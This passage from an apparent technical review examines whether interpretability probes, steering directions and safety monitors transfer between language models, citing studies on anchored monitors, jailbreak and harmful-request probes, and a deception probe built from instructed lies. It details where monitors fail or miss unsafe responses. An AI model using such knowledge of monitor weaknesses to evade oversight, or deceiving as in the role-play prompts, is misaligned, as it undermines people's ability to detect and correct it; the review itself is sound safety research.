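where *σ* sets most strengths to zero. The detecting weights *w*ᵢ are a probe and the writing direction *d*ᵢ is a displacement, so a transferred feature needs both rules at once. Chen and colleagues obtained the same result by converting B's activation into A's coordinates, applying A's autoencoder and converting the output back.

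The transferred autoencoders were much worse than the originals. Between the two Gemma models, the share of variance they failed to explain rose from 21% to 42%, and in Pythia it rose from 17% to 52%. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because an autoencoder from a smaller model can write to only as many independent directions as the smaller model has. Transfer still saved computation in Pythia, where further training of the transferred autoencoder reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch, including the computation used to fit the map.

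Structural features transferred fairly consistently, but features of meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly, perhaps because larger models use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings. Chen and colleagues separated the two kinds by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A structural feature, such as one for the last comma in a list, would respond to both sentences, whereas a feature for food would respond only to the first.

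The probe tests used eight classification datasets and the two smallest Pythia models. A probe trained on the smaller model's full activations was about as accurate on the larger model's converted activations as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features did better than a random choice of features on most datasets, but did poorly at recognising programming and human languages. Retraining those probes on the same transferred features largely fixed the problem, because the features had kept the information but the old weights no longer combined them correctly.

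The average result of the steering experiment was misleading. The researchers computed a direction for each of 20 European languages and tested whether adding it made the two Gemma models answer English prompts in that language.

| Language | 2B model, own direction | 2B model, direction from 9B | 9B model, own direction | 9B model, direction from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
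| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The German direction transferred almost perfectly and the Czech one almost not at all. In French, the direction from the smaller model worked far better than the larger model's own. That is probably due more to a poor baseline than to a successful transfer, since the larger model's own directions for Italian, Dutch and Portuguese were similarly weak. Languages that were more common in a sample of web text generally transferred better. Chen and colleagues had fitted the maps on text from the same collection as this sample, so they may have used too little Czech and Latvian.

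They suspect a similar reason why directions for following formatting instructions transferred weakly between the chat versions of the two models. Those directions come from the end of a chat prompt, where special tokens mark whose turn it is, but the ordinary web text used to fit the maps contained no such tokens.

### Steering through the output vocabulary

Another way to connect two models is through their unembedding matrices, which have a vector for every token in the vocabulary. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) fitted a linear map from one model's unembedding vectors to another's, using 100,000 tokens. The method requires the two models to have the same tokenizer, but it doesn't need any text or activations.

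Lee and colleagues expected this to work because adding a token's unembedding vector to the last activation raises that token's score, and much of what an earlier layer adds to the residual stream persists to the end. Many steering directions also lie close to the unembedding vectors of relevant tokens. For example, some directions for valuing immediate rewards, when reversed, were close to the vectors for "wait" and "delay".

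Lee and colleagues transferred directions for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and willingness to accept changes to one's goals, from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 to the 8B version. In most cases the transferred direction changed the 8B model's answers to multiple-choice questions in much the same way as the model's own direction did. Transferred directions also made GPT-2 models less toxic. All these transfers were within a family, and the Llama results are presented as curves, without a calculation of how much of the effect carried over. Token geometry was much less similar across the sizes of Gemma 2 than across those of the other two families, so a shared developer and tokenizer don't guarantee that the method will work.

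The paper on Jacobian space extends this idea to unrelated families and earlier layers. At a chosen layer, it measures how much each number in the model's final activation changes when each number in the current activation changes slightly. The table of these rates is the Jacobian, *J*, which the paper averages over many positions and texts. For a word with the unembedding vector *g*, written as a column, the direction that most increases the word's score is

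*j* = *J*ᵀ*g*.

These directions, one for each word, make up the model's Jacobian space. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* compared them across 23 language models from five families, using 1,456 words. The similarity between families, measured by debiased CKA, rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in the late layers. It was 0.64 for the unembedding vectors alone, and 0.57 when the researchers kept those vectors but randomised the layers. Training therefore made the effects of the layers more alike across families.

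The steering test used a rotation fitted on 6,000 words to transfer the steering directions for 300 other words, across 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. It covered side effects as well as the effect on the intended word. Steering towards "dog" should also raise "puppy" more than "carburetor", and the transferred direction should do so in the same proportions as the receiving model's own direction. The table gives the rank correlation between the two sets of side effects.

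| Way of transferring a word's direction | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation between Jacobian directions | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Best linear map between Jacobian directions | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Best linear map between unembedding vectors | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The rotation performed 92% as well as the best linear map. The last row is essentially Lee and colleagues' method applied across families. Its score fell to 0.44–0.48 at 20–33% of the depth, where Jacobian directions reached 0.85–0.86. Early layers evidently don't use the coordinates of the output vocabulary, which also weakens the logit lens.

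A word's unembedding vector is strictly a probe, because the model multiplies the final activation by it to get the word's score. A Jacobian direction is likewise a set of weights that predicts how much any small change to the activation will raise the score. Both methods, however, add these vectors to activations as displacements. If two models differ by a rotation, this causes no conflict, because the transfer rules for probes and displacements agree. If they differ by some other linear map, the transferred vector can still raise the right word's score, but its side effects on other words will differ. The agreement on side effects is therefore better evidence for a rotation than the effect on the intended word.

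### Between language and vision

Agreement up to a rotation is weaker between language and vision models. The Jacobian-space researchers used 19 image classifiers trained on photographs labeled with class numbers, without any text. They treated each class as a word and fitted rotations on some of the classes. For held-out classes, a direction transferred from a language model raised the correct class's odds about twentyfold relative to the other classes. Transfer from the image classifiers to language models had a similar effect.

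On a logarithmic scale, the twentyfold increase was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction, and 20% in the opposite direction. About two-thirds of the increase also occurred in closely related classes, so much of what transferred was a broad category such as "dog" rather than a breed. The rotation achieved 84–85% of what the best linear map did. The claim that the models agree approximately up to a rotation therefore holds for the part that a linear map can transfer, which is the smaller part here.

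The image generator SDXL gave stronger results, but it was trained on images paired with text. When the researchers added a rotated direction to SDXL's representation of the prompt, it drew the new object in 55% of images, compared with 89% for its own directions and 66% for the best linear map. Rotated vectors from GloVe, a simple method that only records which words occur near each other, produced the object in 43% of images. Word statistics could therefore explain much of this transfer.

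The agreement did not extend to DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision models trained on images without class labels. Even with classifiers added on top, their Jacobian spaces matched those of language models less well than a baseline with randomised layers did. Their activations do resemble those of language models, so this is another case of similar representations having different effects on the output.

### Limits in models that use tools

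In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied models that can call tools, for example to search records or change system settings. They computed a direction associated with harmful tool calls in a smaller model, then used a map fitted on harmless inputs to transfer it to a larger model of the same family.

Subtracting the transferred direction from Llama-3.1-70B's activations reduced its harmful calls from about 48% to 13% of responses. In Ministral-3-14B, the share fell from 19% to 11%. Accuracy on legitimate tool tasks hardly changed in either model. But the estimated reduction for Llama ranged from 12 to 39 percentage points, depending on which AI model judged the responses.

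The method also required access to the larger model's activations to fit the map, and the researchers chose how strongly to steer the model by observing its behaviour. Transferred directions had no consistent advantage over directions computed in the larger model itself. In one test on Llama-3.1-70B, a control direction computed from shuffled labels changed behaviour more than the transferred direction, although random directions had almost no effect. A large change in behaviour is therefore not enough to show that the intended concept transferred.

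### Is the map to blame?

If probes really transfer better than steering directions, models may be more similar in how they represent an input's content than in how they use that information. That would fit the DINOv2 case. But the map itself could produce the same pattern, because regression suits probes better than steering directions.

Because least squares fits each output separately, the transferred probe is close to the best linear estimate, on the fitting texts, of the score that A's probe would have given. Errors in the parts of A's activation that the probe doesn't use don't affect this estimate. To transfer a steering direction, the map must predict how B's activation should change when A's activation is pushed in a chosen direction, possibly one along which activations rarely vary in the fitting texts. But the map was fitted only to differences that occur together in ordinary sentences.

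Errors in direction also weaken steering when the side effect is fixed. Suppose a transferred direction has a cosine of 0.6 with B's own and only the shared component changes the behaviour. If both directions disturb neutral text equally, the transferred one has about 60% of the effect. In ten of Sadeghi and Becker's 12 comparisons, the cosine between the transferred mean difference and the model's own was 0.53–0.81, roughly matching the share of the effect they found was retained. The two sentiment transfers into Gemma are exceptions. Their cosines were slightly negative, but they kept 70% and 72% of the effect, probably because most of Gemma's own mean difference is unrelated to sentiment.

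Direct evidence shows that the maps lose some information. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48–70% of the variance in the receiving model's activations on new neutral texts, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Bonás and colleagues compressed activations to their 256 main directions of variation before fitting each map, and this step preserved only 24–59% of the harmful-call direction's squared length. The Qwen pair had the smallest share preserved, yet its transferred direction changed behaviour the most. The preserved share is therefore a poor guide to how much a direction will change behaviour, at least when researchers choose a different steering strength for each model.

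None of these results shows how much of the gap the map causes. Researchers could refit the maps on unlabelled text about the same subjects and check whether steering improves more than probing. They could also map B's own steering direction into A and back, then use the result to steer B. If the direction kept its full effect, the maps would be preserving the information needed for steering, and the loss between models would more likely reflect a real difference in how they use the concept. If it lost much of its effect, the cause could be either the maps or the lack of a counterpart in A.

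### Where a concept can be read and where it can be changed

Sadeghi and Becker used layers at about 0.44 of the depth for all their transfers between models, so the transfers don't show whether layers at other relative depths would have matched as well. But they repeated the probing and steering at ten depths within each model, and those results are directly relevant to processing stages.

At seven-eighths of the depth, the best truthfulness probes still had AUROCs of 0.94–0.95. Steering along the mean difference had the largest effect on which answer the model preferred at a relative depth of 0.31 in Llama and 0.44 in Qwen and Gemma. By seven-eighths of the depth, that effect had fallen to 2% of its peak in Llama, 6% in Gemma and 23% in Qwen, even though probes could still read truthfulness there.

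Sentiment steering followed a different pattern. Its effect rose until about the middle of the stack, then stayed high in Llama, kept rising in Qwen and declined moderately in Gemma. The sentiment test measured whether the next word would be positive or negative, which is closer to the work of the last layers than choosing a true answer is. The side effect was constant within each layer but not between layers, so the exact profiles are uncertain. Even so, truthfulness steering peaked before the midpoint in three separately developed models and then faded, which is better evidence of a shared order than a successful transfer at one matched layer.

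## Can a monitor built for one model family work on another?

A fitted map can let a probe trained on one model family work on another, but researchers have to fit a new map for every pair of models. Bakker and Louizos avoid this by choosing a fixed set of example inputs as anchors, describing every other input by its distance to each anchor, and applying the same frozen probe to these descriptions in any model. Luca Moschella and colleagues introduced such descriptions in 2023 as "relative representations" and used them to join parts of separately trained networks. Bakker and Louizos ask whether relative representations also preserve the information in a language model's activations about the model's behaviour.

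### Anchored monitoring

The method has six steps.

1. Pick several hundred anchors at random from the training examples.
2. Run the anchors through the first model. For each one, join the activations of all layers into a single long vector, which in Llama-3.1-8B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.
3. Do the same for every other training example, and compute the angle between its vector and each anchor's.
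4. Train a linear probe on these angles, using the labels.
5. Run the same anchors through the second model, which requires no labels.
6. Compute the angles for new inputs to the second model and apply the probe unchanged.

If *g*(*x*) is the joined vector for an input *x*, its distance to anchor *a* is

*θ*(*x*, *a*) = arccos[*g*(*x*) · *g*(*a*) / (‖*g*(*x*)‖ ‖*g*(*a*)‖)].

Each input becomes a list with one number per anchor, whatever the model's width and depth. Rotating the activations doesn't change the angles, even if each layer has its own rotation, and neither does scaling them all by the same factor. Shifting the activations, or stretching them along some directions, changes the angles. No map is fitted to correct these differences, so the probe works only to the extent that the two models' angles already match.

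Suppose each joined vector holds only two numbers, so its direction can be given as an angle. In model A, three anchors point at 0°, 60° and 120°, a harmful request at 20° and a harmless one at 100°. In model B, the vectors are rotated by roughly 180° and the angles between them are slightly different. The anchors point at 180°, 245° and 295°, the harmful request at 205° and the harmless one at 275°. The probe has the weights (−1, 0, 1), so it subtracts the distance to the first anchor from the distance to the third.

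| Request | Distances to the anchors in A | Score in A | Distances to the anchors in B | Score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20°, 40°, 100° | 80 | 25°, 40°, 90° | 65 |
| Harmless | 100°, 40°, 20° | −80 | 95°, 30°, 20° | −75 |

The anchored probe ranks the two requests correctly in both models, whereas an ordinary probe that reads the first number of each vector would rank them correctly in A but in reverse in B. The anchored scores still differ slightly between models, so a monitor that flags scores above 70 would catch the harmful request in A and miss it in B.

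### Results by task

Bakker and Louizos tried the method on three kinds of monitoring.

- Factual answers: just before the model answers a multiple-choice question, the probe predicts which option is correct.
- Safety labels: the model responds to prompts from BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, two collections that include harmful requests. The probe predicts whether Llama Guard, a separate safety classifier, will label the response unsafe.
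- Mathematical correctness: after the first 128 tokens of a solution, the probe predicts whether the final answer will be right.

The first two tasks used six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. The mathematics task used four models, one each from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Allen Institute for AI's OLMo families. Each model in turn was the target, and the others supplied the probes. The last column of the table gives the result for the single source whose probe did best on the other source models. Choosing the source this way requires no labels from the target.

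| Task and dataset | Ordinary probe trained on target | Anchored probe trained on target | Transferred, average over sources | Transferred, chosen source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Factual answers, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Factual answers, SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Safety labels, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
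| Safety labels, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| Mathematical correctness, MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

The figures are AUROCs, and those for factual answers come from questions with two options. Anchoring alone reduces a probe's performance little. Within a single model, a probe using 300 or 600 angles did about as well as an ordinary probe using thousands of activation values.

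With the chosen source, transferred probes kept 85.0% of the above-chance AUROC for safety labels, 88.1% for mathematical correctness and 90.7% for factual answers, counting questions with two and four options. In mathematics, the transferred probe performed as well as a probe trained with labels on the target model.

Some of these transfers stay within a family, because the six models include two Llama models and three Qwen models. For safety labels, the average AUROC was 0.849 within a named family and 0.808 across families, so relatedness helps somewhat but does not explain most of the result.

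Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B are a useful control because both have 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so an ordinary probe trained on one can run on the other without conversion. Probes transferred this way, without alignment, performed at about chance, with an average AUROC of 0.480 on the multiple-choice tests and 0.497 on safety labels. Individual multiple-choice results ranged from 0.196 to 0.695, as one might expect if a probe's direction has an arbitrary meaning in the other model. Anchored probes averaged 0.940 on the same multiple-choice tests.

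The transferred probes for factual answers may be less useful than they look, because they could be detecting which option the model is about to choose. Bakker and Louizos trained separate probes to predict that choice, and these kept 99.1% of their above-chance AUROC after transfer. The models chose correctly on 68.8% of the two-option questions in TruthfulQA, 87.4% in MMLU and 95.8% in SciQ, and the AUROC of the transferred factual probes rose in the same order. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between the target model's accuracy and the AUROC of the probes transferred into it was 0.976.

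A probe that mostly repeats the model's choice would score well on an accurate model but could not flag its mistakes. Scoring the transferred probes only on questions the target model gets wrong would show whether they do this.

### Where transfer failed

The clearest failure was in mathematics, where the chosen source probe had an AUROC of 0.524 when Bakker and Louizos applied it to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model outside the original pool. An anchored probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B reached 0.787, so the angles contained the information, but in a form the transferred probe could not use. They point out that GPT-OSS is the only mixture-of-experts model in the mathematics test, though the comparison can't isolate the cause. GPT-OSS also reasons at length before it answers, so its first 128 tokens may be a different kind of text from those of the other models. The failure is specific to the task,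 because probes for factual answers transferred to the same model with an average AUROC of 0.944.

Safety probes also did worse on families outside the pool.

| Target | BeaverTails, trained on target | BeaverTails, transferred | Toxic-chat, trained on target | Toxic-chat, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.951 | 0.792 | 0.896 | 0.876 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.856 | 0.630 | 0.869 | 0.726 |
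| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.852 | 0.575 | 0.731 | 0.669 |

The BeaverTails figures are very uncertain because these newer models rarely respond unsafely. At GPT-OSS's rate of 1.5%, a test set of 200 prompts contains only three unsafe responses, and the standard error of GPT-OSS's transferred AUROC is 0.126. Toxic-chat has more unsafe responses. Its results range from almost complete transfer on OLMo to a substantial loss on Gemma, where the standard error is again large.

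Transfer into weak models was close to chance. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 55.8% of the two-option TruthfulQA questions correctly, and probes from the other five models averaged an AUROC of 0.464 on it, although its own probe worked well. Transfer was also close to chance within the Llama family on a larger set of MMLU questions, where probes from the 8B and 70B models scored 0.512 and 0.505 on the 1B model, compared with 0.682 for its own probe. But the 1B model's probe scored 0.948 on the 70B model, almost as high as the 70B model's own probe at 0.960.

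Asymmetries between source and target mattered more than family membership. Safety probes transferred well to Mistral-7B (average AUROC 0.844) but poorly from it (0.664). On BeaverTails, the anchored probe from Mistral scored 0.429 when applied to Llama-3.1-8B, worse than guessing and no better than the unaligned probe. Mistral gave unsafe responses more often than the other models, but this alone doesn't explain the result, since AUROC doesn't depend on how common the positive class is.

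Changing the dataset along with the model caused further losses. Safety probes that Bakker and Louizos trained on BeaverTails scored 0.651 on another model's responses to Toxic-chat, and 0.796 in the reverse direction. Toxic-chat prompts lie further from their nearest BeaverTails anchor than BeaverTails prompts do from their nearest Toxic-chat anchor, so poor anchor coverage may explain part of the loss. But using anchors from both datasets did not consistently help.

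### One working monitor

A company that replaces its model needs a specific monitor to work on a specific target model, and an average over many pairs of models gives little indication of whether it will. The TruthfulQA average of 0.725 combines one target on which every transferred probe failed with five others that averaged about 0.78, so it would be a poor guide for a company using any of the six.

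Choosing the source by its results on other models doesn't remove this risk. The procedure picked a probe that had worked on the other mathematics models but then failed on GPT-OSS. Bakker and Louizos also tested whether two models' agreement on the distances between anchors could predict failure without labels. Across 90 combinations of model pair, dataset and random seed, this agreement had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with the share of performance that probes kept, and on Toxic-chat the correlation was about zero. CKA was not a reliable guide either.

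The company would therefore have to test the monitor on labelled examples from the new model, which reduces the saving. If 1% of responses are unsafe, it would need to label about 5,000 responses from ordinary use to find 50 unsafe ones.

AUROC is also a generous measure here because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would raise too many false alarms to be practical. Bakker and Louizos therefore report recall, the share of unsafe responses that a probe catches, at a false-positive rate of 10%, where a tenth of safe responses trigger the monitor. On BeaverTails, recall was 82.0% for anchored probes trained on the target and 63.5% for probes transferred from the chosen source. On Toxic-chat, the figures were 65.9% and 53.0%.

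In a set of 1,000 responses, 50 of them unsafe, each monitor would raise 95 false alarms at this setting. Based on the BeaverTails figures, the monitor trained on the target model would catch 41 of the unsafe responses, and the transferred monitor would catch about 32. Misses double from 9 to about 18, although the AUROC falls only from 0.949 to 0.864.

Even these figures depend on a threshold that gives a false-positive rate of exactly 10% on the target's own test data. A threshold carried over from the old model could give a quite different rate, as in the example with three anchors. If almost all traffic is harmless, operators could get close to the intended rate by flagging the highest-scoring tenth, but this would not restore the lost recall.

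### One adapter per model

Other designs need some fitting for each new model but are meant to keep it small. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) connects every model to a shared 3,072-dimensional space. Each model has its own linear encoder into this space and linear decoder out of it, and two small networks shared by all the models do further processing on the way in and out. As with Grant's rotations, the number of fitted maps grows with the number of models, not the number of pairs of models.

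Kim and colleagues trained the system on four models from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families, using activations from halfway up each. The training had three aims:

- a model's activation should survive encoding and decoding;
- decoding it for a second model should give that model's own activation for the same text;
- the same text should land in nearly the same place whichever model encodes it.

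They then froze everything and added OLMo-2-7B by fitting only its own encoder and decoder on unlabelled text. About 10,000 positions in that text were enough to nearly reach the best result.

Probes trained in the shared space on the four original models averaged an AUROC of 0.966 on those models and 0.959 on OLMo. These results look much better than those of Bakker and Louizos, but the tasks are easier. They concern the input text rather than the model's behaviour, and in several the two classes come from different sources. For instance, the toxic examples are online comments and the non-toxic ones are news articles, so a probe could succeed by recognising news. On the four tasks that contrast similar texts from a single dataset, the probes' AUROC on OLMo was 0.970 for harmful requests, 0.968 for sentiment, 0.863 for emotion and 0.853 for social bias. For social bias, it was at least 0.956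 on each of the original models.

Kim and colleagues also decoded OLMo's activations for use with an existing tool that describes Qwen2.5-7B's activations in words. A classifier then used the descriptions to identify which of the nine tasks each text came from. Its accuracy averaged 84.9%, but it recognised only 6% of the sentiment texts. The sentiment probe worked well on OLMo, so the information was probably lost in the decoding or the description.

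The main limitation is that Kim and colleagues selected compatible models beforehand. They fitted a linear map from each candidate's activations to those of Llama-3.2-3B, then checked how often the map picked out the matching text among 4,096. It did so for 98.6–99.6% of texts with four candidates and for 0.1–4.7% with the other five. The rejected models included Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, so the high AUROCs do not apply to some of the best-known families.

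It is unclear why these models failed so badly. Sadeghi and Becker's linear maps explained about half or more of the variance between Llama, Qwen and a larger Gemma 3 model on neutral text, while the maps for Gemma-3-4B explained at most 10%. This gap suggests that how researchers prepare activations and fit the map may matter as much as the choice of model.

### Aligning only what the probes can see

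Most of an activation has no effect on a linear probe's output, so *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) aligns two models only on the part that affects a bank of several probes. If the columns of *W* are the probes' weights, adding a row vector *n* with *nW* = 0 to an activation changes none of their outputs. A singular value decomposition of *W* gives coordinates for the part that does affect them, and eleven independent probes need eleven coordinates instead of several thousand. Lee and Kondor fit a map between the two models' coordinates, using unlabelled texts that both models have processed.

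They also give a theoretical reason to expect a linear relation between models. Suppose that two models produce identical scores for every text, so that *uG* = *vH*, where *u* and *v* are their final activations and *G* and *H* their unembedding matrices. If *H* has full rank, multiplying both sides by *H*ᵀ and solving for *v* gives

*v* = *uGH*ᵀ(*HH*ᵀ)⁻¹,

which is a linear map of *u*. But the argument covers only the last layer, and models from different families do not produce identical scores, or even use the same vocabulary. Lee and Kondor prove an approximate version for models whose scores nearly agree.

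The probes were trained on Qwen2.5-7B and transferred without labels to other Qwen models and to Mistral-7B. The control column shows the result for a target model with random weights.

| Concept | Source model, Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
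| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The toxicity and sentiment monitors worked almost as well on Mistral as on the original model. The monitor for jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training) did not, even though it transferred well to the smaller Qwen model. The other four results would have badly misled a company that most wanted to catch jailbreaks.

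For probes in the bank, aligning only the visible part of the activations worked exactly as well as aligning the full activations, as expected from a regression that fits each output separately. The smaller alignment also shows how well the bank covers a new probe. If little of the new probe's direction lies within the span of the bank, the alignment has no basis for transferring it.

This check worked as intended in simulations but predicted success poorly on real data. Only 1.4% of the direction for privacy violations lay within the bank. That part alone gave an AUROC of 0.677 on Mistral, while the full alignment gave 0.929. Lee and Kondor classify transfers that succeed on every target without such coverage as "silent failures", because nothing certified them in advance. Those monitors still worked, whereas the jailbreaking probe transferred poorly despite being in the bank. Coverage measures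 whether the alignment covered a concept, not whether the target represents it in the same way.

In another test, the target model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and one was selected using the transferred bank's scores. On harmful prompts, the share of responses that complied fell from 39.5% to 19.8% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 73.8% to 58.4% for Mistral, according to an AI judge. On harmless prompts, the selected response was a refusal 5–6% of the time. Transferred probes can thus reduce harm, but they are not accurate enough to be the only safeguard.

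### A deception probe in three families

Deception is harder to detect than toxicity because a lie may look no different from an honest mistake. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested whether a deception probe transfers between Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Each model answered questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once when told to play a role in which the true answer was false. Nyoma represented each activation by its cosine similarity to 48 neutral anchors, using a single layer at a relative depth of 0.65.

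Across the six ordered pairs of models, the transferred probes had AUROCs of 0.87–0.98, averaging 0.933. All the lies came from one role-play template, so the probes might have detected the template rather than the lying. Nyoma therefore added a bluffing game, in which the model had to make the user believe something false. Probes trained on one kind of lie and tested on the other kind in a different family still had an average AUROC of 0.821.

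However, the prompts for lies were longer than the prompts for honest answers. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with neutral filler to equal length, the probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87–0.90, but transfers involving Phi-3 failed or reversed. From Qwen to Phi-3, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe scored almost every honest answer as more deceptive than the lies.

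A result near 0 is more informative than one near 0.5 because it shows that the probe still separated the two classes. The filler, a few meaningless words in the prompt, had moved the honest answers to the wrong side. Nyoma found that the filler disturbed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, but leaves open whether the original transfer depended on length or was real and the padding broke it.

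Besides length, the two conditions differ in their instructions. Every lie followed an instruction to pretend or mislead, and no honest answer did, so even the monitors that still transferred may be detecting the instruction rather than the deception. Such monitors could miss a model that deceives without being instructed to. The experiment shows that some difference between the two conditions has a similar form in at least two small models, but it doesn't establish that the models share a signature of deception.

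### Shared relations and the order of layers

When anchored probes transfer, the models must agree to some extent on how inputs relate to one another. Bakker and Louizos tested this agreement directly by hiding which anchor was which. They gave a matching algorithm only the distances among 600 anchors in each of two models, and it paired 20.7% of the anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% for random pairings. Between families the share was lower, at 10.3% for BeaverTails and 5.3% for Toxic-chat, but still far above chance.

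This agreement says very little about processing stages, because joining all the layers discards their order. The dot product of two joined vectors is a sum over layers,

*g*(*x*) · *g*(*a*) = *h*₁(*x*) · *h*₁(*a*) + *h*₂(*x*) · *h*₂(*a*) + …,

where *h*ₙ is the activation after layer *n*. The lengths in the formula for the angle are sums of the same kind. Shuffling the layers of either model would leave every angle, and so every result, exactly as it was.

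The sum may not reflect all the layers equally. Bakker and Louizos didn't rescale the layers before joining them, so those with the largest activation norms have the most influence. In many models, these are the late layers.

They also tried anchored probes on single layers, using the same relative depth in both models and choosing that depth with data from the source models. These did about as well as the joined vectors, with AUROCs of 0.864 on BeaverTails, 0.820 on Toxic-chat and 0.785 in mathematics. Layers at matching depths therefore have enough in common for a probe to transfer between them. But neither they nor Nyoma report transfers between different relative depths, so layers far apart might have worked equally well.

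The effect of depth was also erratic in a related test, in which nonlinear probes predicted whether a model would call its own response safe. AUROC after transfer was 0.775 at a relative depth of 0.80, 0.895 at 0.85 and 0.746 at 0.90. A processing stage spans several neighbouring layers, so AUROC should have changed more smoothly with depth if transfer depended on shared stages.

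## Does a monitor still work on the model's successor?

When developers make a successor by training the old model further, it starts out with the old model's coordinates. A monitor might therefore work on it without a map or anchors, as long as the training doesn't move the activations too far along the direction the monitor reads.

### Distilled and instruction-tuned successors

Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One successor was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its larger R1 model.

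The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words in both classes, such as "kill" for a Python process and for a person. Tsatsos tested each probe on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. The rotation in the table is the angle between the two models' mean-difference vectors, which point from safe prompts to unsafe ones.

| Base model | AUROC on base | Change, distilled | Rotation, distilled | Change, instruction-tuned | Rotation, instruction-tuned |
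|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 34.9° | −0.006 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35.1° | +0.017 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31.2° | +0.027 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 30.5° | +0.006 | 17.1° |

Tsatsos repeated the test on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and benign ones that sound harmful. The probes were not trained on these prompts, and their AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. The XSTest result for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B is based on only 450 prompts, so it can't rule out a loss of 0.045 or slightly more.

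A turn of 30° sounds large, but it costs a probe little. Suppose that each class forms a round cloud of activations with the same spread in every direction. If the line between the two clouds turns by an angle *θ* away from the probe's weights, the distance between the class averages, as the probe measures it, shrinks by cos *θ*, while the spread stays the same. In terms of *d*′, which measures that distance in standard deviations,

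*d*′(after) = *d*′(before) × cos *θ*.

An AUROC of 0.93 corresponds to a *d*′ of about 2.09. A 30° turn reduces *d*′ to 87% of that, or 1.81, which lowers the AUROC only to 0.90. A 60° turn would lower it to 0.77. *d*′ falls almost to zero only near 90°, the usual angle between unrelated models.

On the distilled models, the probes kept 88–98% of the separation that a probe trained on the successor achieved, more than the 82–86% that the formula predicts from the angles. Part of the rotation probably lies in directions that the probe doesn't use, but four models are too few to be sure, and the instruction-tuned models showed no consistent difference. The successors were also slightly easier to separate than the base models, which offset some of the loss.

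Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to harmfulness, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation rotated them by comparable amounts, so the rotation was not specific to harmfulness. The size of the angle did not predict which probes would lose accuracy, so measuring it can't replace testing the probe. In a preliminary run, models that had undergone only reinforcement learning had activations with a cosine of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, which was too little change to test whether probes survive it.

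### Does the probe read more than the words?

A list of forbidden keywords would still work after every update, because the successor receives the same prompts. A probe's stability across updates therefore matters more if the probe detects something a keyword list would miss.

Tsatsos therefore trained a classifier on the text alone, using short sequences of characters. On XSTest its AUROC was 0.728, and the probes beat it by 0.15–0.20. On OR-Bench its AUROC was 0.640, and the probes' lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. That lead was smallest for Llama, where the uncertainty ranges of the probe and the text classifier overlapped.

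A probe's measured performance depends heavily on which benign prompts are used to test it. When Tsatsos tested probes on toxic prompts and ordinary instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.944. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of the ordinary instructions but 29–42% of OR-Bench's benign prompts. They evidently respond in part to how harmful a request sounds, which a company would not notice if it validated its monitor only on everyday traffic.

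### When fine-tuning makes a monitor stale

Duan found much larger losses after smaller updates. The study used probes for four properties at six layers in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan froze the probes and applied twelve kinds of update to the models. Some were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The others were LoRA fine-tunes for general instructions, safety or the removal of personal information. Duan tested these with the LoRA adjustment kept separate and with it merged into the weights, and also trained one safety adjustment on a quantized model (QLoRA).

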